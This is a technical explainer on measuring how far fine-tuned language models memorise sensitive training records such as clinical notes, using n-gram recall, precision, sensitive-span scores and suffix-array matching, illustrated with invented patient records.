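# Measuring memorisation of sensitive records in fine-tuned language models by n-gram overlap with the training data

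## Fine-tuning on private records, tokens and n-grams

N-gram overlap measures how much of its training data a language model reproduces. An auditor splits the training documents into n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive text units, and counts how many appear in the model's output. The method matters most when the documents are private. Organisations now train language models on medical notes, hiring files, support tickets and student essays, and someone who prompts such a model in the right way can get it to output a patient's name or an applicant's phone number. Here, a record means one private training document of this kind.

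### Why organisations train on their own files

A large language model is first trained as a general-purpose system on a very large body of mostly public text. Fine-tuning trains this base model further on a much smaller collection chosen for one job. Many projects update only a small subset of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, for example, takes this approach to adapt Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write interpretive laboratory reports.

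Fine-tuning on private records is attractive partly because it can improve the quality of a model's output. General models often misread the language of résumés and job descriptions and so match candidates to jobs poorly, according to *Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (2025). *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports that a fine-tuned model at a Swiss hospital wrote better discharge notes than larger general models, based on physicians' judgments and automated measures.

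Organisations also fine-tune their own models partly to keep private records in-house. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) recommends that companies screen résumés with models on their own machines because résumés contain names and personal histories. In a Japanese primary-care project, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, an open model, on only 500 clinical notes. It scored 0.906 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model that had no extra training. The difference is too small to rule out chance, but similar accuracy is enough for a clinic that does not want to send its notes to an outside company.

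Keeping the files on site protects them during training but does not limit what the trained model can write afterwards. Some organisations therefore strip out personal details before training, as with the customer-call transcripts in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), though redaction removes only the details that a person or program has spotted.

### How training stores one person's details

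A language model is trained to predict the next unit of text from everything before it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next unit, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next unit. The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and about 0.7 when it is 0.5.

Training on an invented note that reads "Mrs Drentig has severe asthma" makes "asthma" a little more probable after "severe", a pattern found in many other notes. It also makes "Drentig" more probable after "Mrs", a pattern found only in this note. Both changes lower the loss, and the loss formula does not favour the general pattern over the private fact.

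*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates memorising records from learning a rule that explains them. The experiment trained small models on synthetic dossiers of job applicants to give each applicant's portal number, which an unstated rule determined from six details in the dossier. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and stored almost none of the individual numbers. When the rule was too hard to find, they could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and application ID, and they did so. On this account, models memorise whatever they cannot work out from the other records.

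Names, phone numbers and record numbers can't be predicted from the surrounding text, just as nothing in an essay predicts the writer's email address. This affects when a model memorises them. On tasks where the whole answer was a secret, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw little memorisation until the model had reached its best loss on held-out data, and a steep rise after that. On student essays, where a few personal details sit inside a lot of learnable prose, memorisation rose from the start. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) reports a similar early rise in models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples each. Exact copying climbed steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best held-out results.

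Ordinary training logs give some warning of memorisation. *Before the Ticket* (2026) describes a computing centre's support desk that fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on resolved tickets. In the third epoch, training loss fell to about 0.70 while held-out loss rose to between 1.17 and 1.18. The developers read this as the model beginning to memorise its training answers, and an automatic rule ended the run. But held-out loss is an average, and a few unusual records barely affect it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 examples with a random four-digit "favourite number" among 2,000 training examples. The models memorised those numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the 20 alone, because the ordinary examples kept the average loss improving for several more epochs, and the models saw the secrets again in each one.

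Models can also memorise details that are irrelevant to the task. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to draft follow-up plans. The plans did not require the personal names in the summaries, but after fine-tuning, a small Llama model gave those names markedly higher probability than before.

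### Memorised text and likely text

From here on, memorisation means that a model reproduces some content, or gives it a higher probability, because a particular record was in its training data. The causal condition is needed because much of the text in any record is predictable, so a model can write something true of a record it has never seen.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a prompt that reads "The murder was committed by". A model may well continue with "John Doe", and that exact sentence may well be in the training data, but the name is a stock placeholder and would be a good guess regardless. They make the point with Bayes' rule. For an opening p and a continuation s,

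P(s | p) = P(s) × [P(p | s) / P(p)].

The factor P(s) measures how common the continuation is after any opening. The factor in brackets measures how closely the continuation is tied to this opening, and only a high value of that factor suggests memorisation. Tiwari and colleagues applied a similar test to text from the training data of two families of open models, and found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised were just common.

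Personal details can be guessable too. Given a person's name, a model can often produce a working email address by joining the first name, a full stop and the surname to a familiar domain. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already revealed. Correct recoveries came almost entirely from prompts that revealed most of it; in some cases the text just before a phone number contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When they excluded these prompts, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they tested. Their models were trained on a huge public web collection, so the near-zero figure is weak evidence about a model trained for several passes over a few thousand hospital files. Correct guesses are just as much of a problem when measuring memorisation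 in that model.

In the hospital experiment, Szep and colleagues gave each model the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted exact matches. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters went from 25 matches before fine-tuning to 91 after, while one with 8 billion parameters went from 83 to 48. The larger model's 48 matches would look like a leak on their own, but it had produced more matches before it was fine-tuned on the files.

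The clearest way to establish that a model produces a string because it was trained on a particular record is to train some models with the record and others without it, then compare them. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation, and measuring it takes many training runs. A substitute that needs less computation is a single reference model, meaning one not trained on the record. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the records into random halves and train one model on each, so that each model serves as the reference for the other's half. If the fine-tuned model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.45 after "severe" and the reference gives 0.40, the prediction reflects general medical English. If the fine-tuned model gives "Drentig" a probability of 0.3 after "Mrs" and the reference gives 0.00001, the record is the likely explanation.

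### Tokens

The units of text here are tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most recent language models use byte-pair encoding, which *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) describes. The method starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the merges in a fixed order until none fits, so the same string always produces the same tokens, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes.

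Here is a toy tokeniser with six merges, applied to a common word and to the invented surname.

| Merge, in order | "patient" | "Drentig" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | p · a · t · i · e · n · t | D · r · e · n · t · i · g |
| e + n | p · a · t · i · en · t | D · r · en · t · i · g |
| t + i | p · a · ti · en · t | D · r · en · ti · g |
| p + a | pa · ti · en · t | D · r · en · ti · g |
| ti + en | pa · tien · t | D · r · en · ti · g |
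| pa + tien | patien · t | D · r · en · ti · g |
| patien + t | patient | D · r · en · ti · g |

This process, called subword tokenisation, leaves the common word whole and the surname in five pieces. Real vocabularies are far larger, so the pieces are usually longer, but they need not match syllables or units of meaning. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, found that one current tokeniser splits "antibiotics" into "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics". Capital letters also affect the split. Another tokeniser keeps "Hollywood" whole but splits "hollywood" into three pieces.

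Tokenisers split most first names into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter rolls through 12 tokenisers. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12, and about 23,000 were in at least one. "Emily" is typically one token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". Names that are short or frequent are more likely to be a single token. Among the more frequent names, 47% of those associated with white voters were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 18% of those associated with Black voters.

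Rare surnames break up for the same reason. A string becomes a token only if it is frequent enough in the text used to build the tokeniser, a threshold that Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) formalise in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's tokeniser, so a surname that appears in hundreds of a clinic's notes still reaches the model in fragments. Most tokenisers split numbers into groups of up to three digits and some split them into single digits, according to *TokDrift* (2025), so the record number 4827193 may be three tokens (482, 719, 3) or seven. This splitting affects the scores, because a match on a fragment of a name is much weaker evidence than a match on the whole name.

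### N-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Suppose a full-size tokeniser splits the surname into "Dr", "ent" and "ig". The invented note then has eight tokens, counting the full stop:

Mrs · Dr · ent · ig · has · severe · asthma · .

Its 3-grams are:

- Mrs · Dr · ent
- Dr · ent · ig
- ent · ig · has
- ig · has · severe
- has · severe · asthma
- severe · asthma · .

The note has six 3-grams. In general, a text of T tokens contains T − n + 1 n-grams, because an n-gram can start at any token that has at least n − 1 tokens after it. The note has eight 1-grams, five 4-grams, one 8-gram and no 9-grams. Four of its six 3-grams contain some part of the surname, though the surname is one word out of five.

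Some studies count words instead of tokens, which changes the number of n-grams. The note has five words, not counting the full stop, and so three word 3-grams. A figure for "3-gram overlap" is hard to interpret without knowing which unit the researchers counted.

### What the auditor does

The auditor in this setting holds the training records and can run the fine-tuned model, which is a stronger position than an outside attacker's. An attacker who extracts a phone number from the model may not know whether it is real or whose it is, while the auditor can look it up in the records.

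Researchers prompt the model and compare its output with the records. Szep and colleagues, for example, prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name in a training record, let it generate up to 25 tokens, and checked whether the name appeared. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts unrelated to any record, such as a request for a list of email addresses, and collected 20,000 continuations for each language and type of detail.

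A prompt can test memorisation only if it doesn't contain the answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models to copy an applicant's phone number from a dossier. At test time, they removed the dossier and left only the applicant's name and application ID, because a model given the dossier could copy the number without having memorised it.

Three kinds of measure test for memorisation. N-gram overlap counts how many of the records' n-grams reappear in the model's output, in any order. Verbatim extraction gives the model the start of a record and checks whether it reproduces the continuation exactly. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour, usually the probability it assigns to a text, to infer whether that text was in the training data.

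## How n-gram recall is computed

N-gram recall is the share of a record's n-grams that also appear in the model's output. To compute it, an auditor prompts the fine-tuned model, splits the record and the output into tokens, counts the matching n-grams and divides by the number of n-grams in the record. Each step involves choices, and auditors who choose differently can report very different figures for the same model.

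### Prompts

The most direct prompt is the start of the record. The auditor splits the record into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and looks for the suffix in the output. Slack and Al Moubayed used prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and a fixed 20-token suffix. Shorter prefixes often occurred in more than one text, so they had no single correct continuation, and longer ones would have excluded many of their shorter examples. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, split reports of drug side effects, which averaged 36 tokens, in half.

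Auditors have to score only the suffix of a record, against only the model's continuation, because counting the prompt inflates recall. If an auditor prompts with the first 20 tokens of a 40-token record and scores the whole record against the prompt and output together, the prompt alone supplies 19 of the 39 2-grams, and recall is 0.49 before the model has written anything. The model can also copy a value from the prompt if the value occurs twice in the record. To prevent this when testing student essays, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues started the prompt just after the value's previous occurrence.

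Other prompts contain none of the record, so their outputs are closer to what an ordinary user might see. In *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*, Borkar (2023) drew 2,000 samples of 256 tokens from a fine-tuned GPT-2, using either an empty prompt or ten random tokens of web text.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares prompts of this kind with prefixes. It tests three open models with public training corpora and measures the longest run of tokens in each output that also occurs in the corpus. This run averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the start of a training document, and 13 to 18 when the prompt was an ordinary sentence. With no prompt or one common word, the models copied about as much as they did from prefixes in three of the four pairings of model and corpus, though most of that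 text was duplicated licences, code and templates. These figures, too, are for models trained on huge public corpora, not models fine-tuned on a few thousand notes.

Even everyday sentences can appear in the training data. Barmina and colleagues removed every test sentence that appeared whole in the corpus. For one corpus, this removed 826 of 2,000 English sentences that volunteers had written.

### Decoding

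The auditor also needs a rule for picking each next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single output. Sampling picks tokens at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more often sampling picks the most probable tokens.

The temperature can change the score greatly. In one of Savine's tests, a report on two cases of a drug reaction appeared 16 times in the fine-tuning data. At temperature 0.1, the model reproduced all 26 tokens of the suffix. At 0.5 and 1.0, its longest correct run was 6 tokens, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.2. Each figure comes from one output, so the results are partly due to chance.

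Sampling also lets the auditor collect several outputs per prompt; Barmina and colleagues collected ten, at temperature 0.7. The auditor can then average the recall of the ten outputs, or pool them and count an n-gram as recalled if it appears in any of them. If an n-gram appears in a single output with probability q, it appears in at least one of m independent outputs with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

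For q = 0.05, the pooled figure is 0.40 with ten outputs and 0.99 with a hundred, while the averaged figure stays near 0.05 however many outputs there are. Pooling makes sense if the worry is a persistent attacker, but a pooled figure means little unless the auditor also reports the number of outputs, m.

### Tokenising both texts

The auditor should split the record and the output with the same tokeniser. The safest method is to convert the output back to plain text and tokenise that, because a model can spell a surname with different tokens from those the tokeniser would choose, and identical strings would then fail to match. The first word of a text can also fail to match, since many tokenisers use one token for a word at the start of a text and another for the same word after a space. Barmina and colleagues looked up their test sentences both ways. They also measured every match in Llama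 2 tokens, whichever model they were testing, so that a run of 30 tokens was comparable across models.

Language models sometimes repeat one symbol for hundreds of tokens, and these repetitions match text such as empty tables in the training data. Barmina and colleagues discarded an output if fewer than half of its non-space characters were letters and a standard compression program shrank it to less than a tenth of its size. This removed at most 75 of the 10,000 outputs in any setting.

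### Recall and precision

Write |r| for the number of tokens in the record r and |o| for the number in the output o. Then

recall_n = (n-grams of r that also appear in o) / (|r| − n + 1)

precision_n = (n-grams of o that also appear in r) / (|o| − n + 1)

Recall is the share of the record's n-grams that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the record. A model that reproduces a whole record and then adds ten pages of new text has a recall of 1 and a precision close to 0. If it writes only the last three tokens of a long record, precision is 1 and recall is close to 0. Auditors can also compute precision against all the training records at once. Subtracting that figure from 1 gives n-gram novelty, the share of generated n-grams that occur nowhere in the training data.

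Here is an invented record of 18 tokens:

Patient · Mar · isk · a · Ok · af · or · was · admitted · with · chest · pain · ; · record · number · 44 · 71 · 09

Suppose the model produces two outputs. Output A has 15 tokens and describes another patient, Marek Bell, whose name and number the model has made up:

Patient · Mar · ek · Bell · was · admitted · with · chest · pain · ; · record · number · 44 · 20 · 13

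Output B has 12 tokens:

File · 44 · 71 · 09 · belongs · to · Mar · isk · a · Ok · af · or

| n | Recall, A | Recall, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/18 = 0.61 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 9/17 = 0.53 | 7/17 = 0.41 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| 4 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 8 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0/11 = 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0/5 = 0 |

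Output A has higher recall than Output B at every n, but does not identify anyone. It shares only the standard wording, the first piece of a first name and the first two digits of a number with the record, whereas Output B contains Mariska Okafor's full name and complete record number.

The reason is the length of the matching runs. A run of L matching tokens contains L − n + 1 matching n-grams, or none if L is smaller than n. Output A has one run of nine tokens, from "was" to "44", which contributes six 4-grams and two 8-grams. Output B has a run of six tokens (the name) and a run of three (the record number). At n = 4, the name contributes three matches and the record number is too short to contribute any. Plain recall weights every n-gram equally, so a long stretch of standard wording counts for more than a short identifier.

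### Repeated n-grams

No n-gram occurs twice in that record, but in many records some do. Take a form that reads "Allergies: none. Medication: none. Surgery: none.", with each word and punctuation mark as one token. It has 12 tokens and 11 2-grams. The 2-grams ": none" and "none ." occur three times each, so only seven are distinct. Suppose the model writes "Diet: none." There are three reasonable ways to compute recall:

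- Counting distinct 2-grams, the output has two of the seven, and recall is 0.29.
- Counting every occurrence in the record whose 2-gram appears anywhere in the output, it has six of the 11, and recall is 0.55.
- Pairing each occurrence in the record with at most one occurrence in the output, it has two of the 11, and recall is 0.18.

A repetitive template inflates the score least when each distinct n-gram is counted only once. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) defines its score over the set of distinct n-grams in a text and labels the text memorised when the score passes a chosen threshold.

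### Order and position

The formulas above do not depend on where in the output a match appears. The tokens inside each n-gram must be in the right order, but the n-grams can come in any order. Output B therefore gets credit for both the name and the number, although they appear in reverse order.

Stricter rules also require tokens to match by position. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares each output token with the token at the same position in the true continuation, then divides the number of matches by the length of the continuation. One extra word can sharply lower this score. If the true continuation is "with chest pain; record number 44 71 09" and the model writes "with severe chest pain; record number 44 71 09", everything after "with" is shifted by one place, and the score is 1/9, counting the semicolon as a token. Order-free 2-gram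 recall for the same output is 7/8.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, also fix the position, but they limit the damage from an early mistake. They were looking for test questions that had found their way into training data. For each question they chose five starting points at random, gave the model all the text before each point, and checked whether the next n tokens were exactly right. Their score, which they call n-gram accuracy, is

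(number of exact n-gram predictions) / (number of texts × 5).

Because each prompt contains the true text up to the starting point, a mistake at one point doesn't affect predictions at other points. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, got all the 5-grams right in 223 questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

Some scores fall between these extremes by requiring matches to be in order but allowing gaps. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) uses it alongside exact matching. If we match tokens instead of words and divide the sequence's length by the record's length, output A scores 11/18. Output B scores 6/18 because its record number comes before the name and so falls outside the longest ordered sequence.

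*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) defines near-verbatim recall as the share of a reference text's words that lie in ordered, nearly exact stretches of at least 20 words. This minimum length suits the paper's copyrighted passages, but it would make the measure useless for Mariska Okafor's record, which has fewer than 20 words and would score zero even if the model reproduced all of it.

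### One record or the whole training set

A model prompted with the start of one patient's record can go on to reproduce part of another's, so comparing the output only with the rest of the first record can miss disclosures. If Marek Bell were a real patient with a record in the training set, output A would disclose his details, but an auditor who compared it only with Okafor's record would miss this.

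Comparing every output with every record catches such cases. It is also the only option when the prompt doesn't come from a record. Borkar searched each GPT-2 sample for n-grams shared with any part of the fine-tuning data, and found passages of more than 100 tokens from Wikipedia articles in that data. In another test, Borkar mixed 6,523 email addresses from a public archive of company emails into a fine-tuning set, and the model output 44 of them (0.7%). But searching more records produces more chance matches, because they contain more n-grams.

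An auditor can reduce these uninformative matches by excluding n-grams that are common among the records. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage only on sentence fragments that are unique within the training data. In the invented example, if other records also contained "was admitted with chest pain; record number 44", output A would lose all six of its 4-gram matches and output B would keep its three.

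*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counts how many times each of the 43 8-grams in a 50-token suffix occurs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, then adds up the counts. Unlike a share, this total has no upper limit, because a single 8-gram that occurs 1,000 times elsewhere adds 1,000 to it. In four datasets, which included company emails and chatbot conversations, the totals for three categories of memorised sequence were much higher than for similar sequences that the model had not memorised. High n-gram recall on a record can therefore come from text that the record shares with many others.

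### Several values of n at once

Slack and Al Moubayed pool three sizes, n = 4, 5 and 6, after finding that these gave a good signal at a manageable cost. For each training text d they take M_d, the fraction of n-grams of these sizes that match between the model's output and the true suffix, ignoring order. Their n-gram memorisation score is the average over the whole dataset D:

score = 100 × (sum of M_d over all texts in D) / |D|.

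The paper does not specify the denominator of M_d. It could be the number of n-grams in the suffix, which would make the score a kind of recall, or the number in the output, which would make it precision. It is also unclear whether n-grams of all three sizes are counted together or each size gets its own fraction and the three are averaged. In the invented example, if the whole record is the target, output A has 15 matches across the three sizes. The record has 42 n-grams of those sizes and the output has 33, so the score is 36 as recall and 45 as precision. Averaging three separate fractions makes little difference (for recall, 35.5 instead of 35.7). The choice of denominator may not have mattered much in the paper's experiments either, because the suffix always had 20 tokens, and if the model also generated 20, both texts would contain 48 n-grams.

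Pooling 4-, 5- and 6-grams gives long runs of matching tokens more weight than counting 4-grams alone. A run of eight matching tokens contains five 4-grams, four 5-grams and three 6-grams, or 12 matches in all. Two separate runs of four matching tokens contain two matches, both 4-grams. With 4-grams alone, the counts would be five and two.

### The longest run

Savine counts only the longest n-gram that the output shares with the true suffix, and divides its length by the length of the suffix. With the whole record as the target, output A scores 9/18 and output B scores 6/18. The record number in output B adds nothing to its score because the name is a longer match.

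Savine uses three outputs for one training text to show a weakness of n-gram recall. The text links kidney failure in newborns to the mother's use of the drug nimesulide. An output ending in "maternal nimesulide use" copies the text exactly and scores 100%. One ending in "maternal nimesulide intake" scores 85%, and one ending in "maternal use of nimesulide" scores 54%, although all three contain the same medical information.

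Savine also describes a version that divides by the length of the shorter text and calls the text memorised if the result passes a threshold. An output containing only "44 71 09" would then score 1 against Okafor's record, whereas dividing by the record's length would give 3/18.

### The trigram test for near-duplicates

Before n-gram scores became common in work on fine-tuning, researchers used 3-grams, or trigrams, to decide whether two texts were near-duplicates. Early work on extracting training data from GPT-2 used the following rule to remove repeats from the model's samples. List the word trigrams of each text, keeping repeats, and call text s₁ a duplicate of s₂ if

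|tri(s₁) ∩ tri(s₂)| ≥ |tri(s₁)| / 2,

that is, if s₂ contains at least half of the trigrams of s₁. The rule is lopsided: a short text copied from a long one is a duplicate of it, while the long one may not be a duplicate of the short one.

Mattern, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing*, adopted this idea to check whether synthetic film and product reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2 were copies of the real reviews in its training data. But the formula they print is different:

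|g₃(x) ∪ g₃(y)| ≥ 2 × min(|g₃(x)|, |g₃(y)|),

where g₃ is the set of a text's trigrams. It has a union where the GPT-2 rule has an intersection, and this reverses the result. Take two unrelated reviews with 100 trigrams each. Their union has 200 trigrams and the right-hand side is also 200, so the formula makes them duplicates. Two identical reviews have a union of 100, which is less than 200, so the formula makes them different.

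The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint. It would have flagged nearly all the generated reviews as duplicates, but Mattern and colleagues found at most 30 duplicates in any set of 6,000 or 10,000. Anyone who implements the test from the paper's formula will get meaningless results.

### Merging matches into regions

A long copied passage produces many overlapping n-gram matches, but an auditor often wants to see the passage itself. Auditors usually mark every token of the record that is in at least one matching n-gram, then join neighbouring marked tokens into regions. At n = 4, output A's six matches merge into one nine-token region, and output B's three matches merge into the six tokens of the name.

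The regions also give another score, coverage, which is the share of the record's tokens that they contain. Coverage is 9/18 = 0.50 for output A, against a 4-gram recall of 0.40, and 6/18 = 0.33 for output B, against 0.20. It is easier than recall to explain to a hospital's managers because it is the proportion of the note that the model reproduced, but the two scores are easy to confuse in a report.

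Merging overlapping matches can create a passage that the model never wrote. Suppose a record contains "chest pain radiating", the output reads "chest pain. Pain radiating", and the auditor ignores capital letters. At n = 2, "chest pain" and "pain radiating" both match. They overlap on "pain", so they merge into "chest pain radiating", which appears nowhere in the output. The auditor can prevent this by checking that the merged text occurs whole in both the record and the output. SimpleTrace, a matching program by Barmina and colleagues, uses a similar check and merges two overlapping matches only if the combined text occurs in the training corpus.

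### Fast matching

Matching for one value of n takes little computation. The program stores every n-gram of the output in a hash table, where lookup time stays roughly constant as the table grows, and then looks up each n-gram of the record. To compare outputs with the whole training set, it stores the records' n-grams instead. A set of 5,000 records of 500 tokens each has about 2.5 million n-grams, which fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

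A hash table works for only one n, however, so an auditor who wants results for many values needs either many tables or a better index. A suffix array serves for all of them. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Here is the suffix array for a corpus of nine tokens, "was admitted with pain ; was admitted with fever":

| Position | Text that starts there |
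|---|---|
| 5 | ; was admitted with fever |
| 7 | admitted with fever |
| 2 | admitted with pain ; was admitted with fever |
| 9 | fever |
| 4 | pain ; was admitted with fever |
| 6 | was admitted with fever |
| 1 | was admitted with pain ; was admitted with fever |
| 8 | with fever |
| 3 | with pain ; was admitted with fever |

All copies of a phrase are next to each other in this list. For example, "admitted with" starts at positions 7 and 2, which are in neighbouring rows. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle row, decides whether the phrase comes before or after it, and repeats this on the remaining half. This takes about 20 steps for a corpus of a million tokens and about 43 for one of six trillion. The number of matching rows is the number of times the phrase occurs.

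The index also makes it easy to find the longest match starting at each token of an output, and these lengths give precision for every n at once. If the longest match starting at a token has length ℓ, the n-gram starting there matches whenever ℓ ≥ n. For output A and the invented record, the lengths are

2, 1, 0, 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0.

Six of these are at least 4 and two are at least 8, which matches the precision column of the table for outputs A and B. Swapping the texts and repeating the procedure gives recall.

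SimpleTrace uses suffix arrays to search entire training corpora. For an output of L tokens, it

1. finds the longest matching span that starts at each token;
2. keeps 5% of L, rounded up, choosing the spans made of the rarest tokens;
3. retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each one;
4. merges overlapping spans, subject to the check described above.

In a test with 360 passages taken from training documents, the index search found every passage and identified the right source document for 357. The other three each occurred in more than ten documents. The largest index covered about six trillion tokens, took up 52 terabytes and needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. A fine-tuning set is millions of times smaller, so an auditor can index one on a laptop.

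Because of step 2, SimpleTrace returns only some of the matches. For an output of 256 tokens it keeps 13 spans, favouring rare wording over common phrases. This helps when looking for the source of a passage, but computing recall as defined above requires all the matches.

### Averaging

The last step combines the scores of individual records into one figure. Slack and Al Moubayed average per record, which gives each record equal weight. Averaging per corpus adds up all the matches and divides by the total number of n-grams, so longer records have more weight.

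Per-record and per-corpus averages can differ greatly. Suppose a training set contains only a support ticket with 17 4-grams, all of which the model reproduces, and a discharge summary with 2,000 4-grams, of which it reproduces 50. The per-record average is (1 + 0.025) / 2 = 0.51, while the per-corpus average is 67/2,017 = 0.03. The per-record figure is usually more useful for privacy, because a long record from someone else doesn't reduce the exposure of the person who wrote the ticket.

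Recall is undefined for records shorter than n tokens because they contain no n-grams. The auditor has to exclude these records or score them as 0, and should report how many there were, because at n = 50 they could make up most of a collection of support tickets.

An average also needs a measure of uncertainty. Ten outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes the average look more certain than it is. Barmina and colleagues therefore draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all ten outputs for each prompt drawn, and recompute the average. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as their confidence interval.

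## Restricting recall to names, identifiers and other sensitive spans

Output A had higher recall than output B at every n because most of Okafor's record is standard wording, which output A copied. Sensitive n-gram recall leaves that wording out. The auditor marks the sensitive spans in the record, here the name (six tokens) and the record number (three tokens), and computes

sensitive recall_n = (n-grams in sensitive spans of r that also appear in o) / (n-grams in sensitive spans of r).

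The name contains five 2-grams and the number contains two. Output A, which describes the made-up Marek Bell, contains none of the seven and scores 0/7, while Output B contains all of them and scores 7/7. This is the ranking a privacy officer would want, but it depends on which n-grams the auditor counts as inside a span and where the spans begin and end.

### Which n-grams count

The scores above count only n-grams that lie wholly inside a span. At n = 4, the name has three 4-grams and the record number has none, so the record number is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. This isn't visible in the final score. Output B scores 3/3. An output with only the name would also score 3/3, and one with only the record number would score 0/3.

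Many sensitive spans are short enough to be missed in this way. A first name that the tokeniser keeps as one token has no 2-gram. This happens more often with white Americans' names than with Black Americans', so a 2-gram score over first names would cover the two groups unequally. The simplest fix is to treat any span shorter than n tokens as one unit that must match in full. At n = 4, the record number then counts as one unit, output B scores 4/4, and an output containing only the number scores 1/4.

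Another rule counts every n-gram that touches a span, that is, contains at least one of its tokens. A span of L tokens in the middle of a record has L + n − 1 of these, so even a one-token name stays in the score. However, the extra n-grams include neighbouring words. At n = 2, Okafor's record gains "Patient · Mar", "or · was" and "number · 44", bringing the total to ten. Output A contains two of these three and scores 2/10, although it names someone else. Output B scores only 7/10 because it puts the name and number into a new sentence. The touching rule suits an auditor who wants to know whether an identifier came out in its original context, but it is a poor measure of whether the identifier came out at all.

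The last option is to check whether each whole span appears in the output, regardless of n. Output A scores 0/2 and output B 2/2. This gives the spans equal weight, whereas under the inside rule the name counts for more than the number because it is longer and supplies five of the seven 2-grams. But with whole-span matching, an output with only "Okafor" scores nothing for the name unless the auditor has marked the first name and the surname as separate spans.

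| Rule | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a span, n = 1 | 2/9 | 9/9 |
| Inside a span, n = 2 | 0/7 | 7/7 |
| Inside a span, n = 4 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Touching a span, n = 2 | 2/10 | 7/10 |
| Touching a span, n = 4 | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Whole span | 0/2 | 2/2 |

(Output A's two matches at n = 1 are chance matches on fragments, "Mar" and "44".)

Identifiers also change form more easily than sentences do. Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, barred a model from writing certain names but still expected an occasional leak, because the list of barred tokens could miss a name capitalised differently. An auditor's matching program will likewise miss "OKAFOR" in capitals or "447109" without spaces unless it first converts both texts to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation from numbers.

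### Finding the spans

The most dependable way to find sensitive spans is to have people mark them. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) used 1,304 clinical notes with 23 kinds of personal detail marked. They counted only the 17 kinds that correspond to identifiers a hospital must remove under the "safe harbor" rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Their list leaves out doctors, hospitals and professions.

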